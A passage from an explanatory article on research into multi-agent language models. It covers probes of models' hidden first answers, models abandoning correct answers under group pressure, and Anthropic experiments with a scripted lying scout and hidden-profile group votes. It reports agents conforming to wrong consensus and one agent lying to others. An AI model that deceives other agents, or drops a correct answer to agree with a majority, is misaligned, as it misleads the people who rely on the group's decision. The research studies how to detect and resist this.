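This doesn't prove that the model secretly believes its first answer, because it can infer the middle step from the question alone. Ni and Zou stress that representing something is different from believing it. Artificially strengthening the original step brought back the original answer in some cases for the two Qwen models, but not for Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou could also use only the 3% to 9% of facts in their collection that each model had learned well enough.

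Reading these hidden traces didn't make groups more accurate either. In the first round of free debates among copies of a model, the agents' stated answers were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 79% for answers inferred from their internal activity.

When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it, the model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. The same change made Llama give in less often, on 71% instead of 90%. Because the effect varies by model, developers should test whether their agents do better when they can see their own first answers.

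### One liar, or one witness

Two experiments by Anthropic show why no single level of skepticism is right. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

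The other experiment was a hidden profile, where the facts every agent has favor the wrong option. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had failed to share the facts or give them enough weight.

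Distrusting a lone dissenter more would help with the scouts, because the scout that contradicts the others is often the liar. It would hurt in the hidden profile, where the dissenter may have the deciding fact. Trusting lone dissenters more would have the opposite effects. The prompts against conformity showed the same trade-off.

But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. To do that, it has to respond to something other than how many agents are on each side. In the scout experiment, the liar contradicts others about facts they can also observe. If one scout reports that a road is clear and two others report that it is blocked, the agent has reason to doubt that scout in future. In a hidden profile, the agent with the deciding fact can dispute the others' conclusion without contradicting their facts. If one member of a hiring group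 says that a candidate's license has expired, and nobody else has seen the license, the others have no such reason to doubt that member.

An agent could therefore track how often other sources contradict each source's facts, without penalizing a source for unpopular conclusions. One of Anthropic's baselines for the scout task works much like this, ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it. Group members could also list the facts that only they have before anyone states a preference, so that the group learns the deciding fact before it forms a consensus.

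Anthropic points to human institutions that serve similar purposes. Reputation discourages lying, and courts discount testimony from people with something to gain while protecting a lone witness. Agents that meet once and remember nothing have no reputation to lose. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but did not act on this unless prompted.

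A record of contradictions can't expose a liar who invents a fact that nobody else could have seen. To catch that kind of lie, the hiring group would have to ask for the license.
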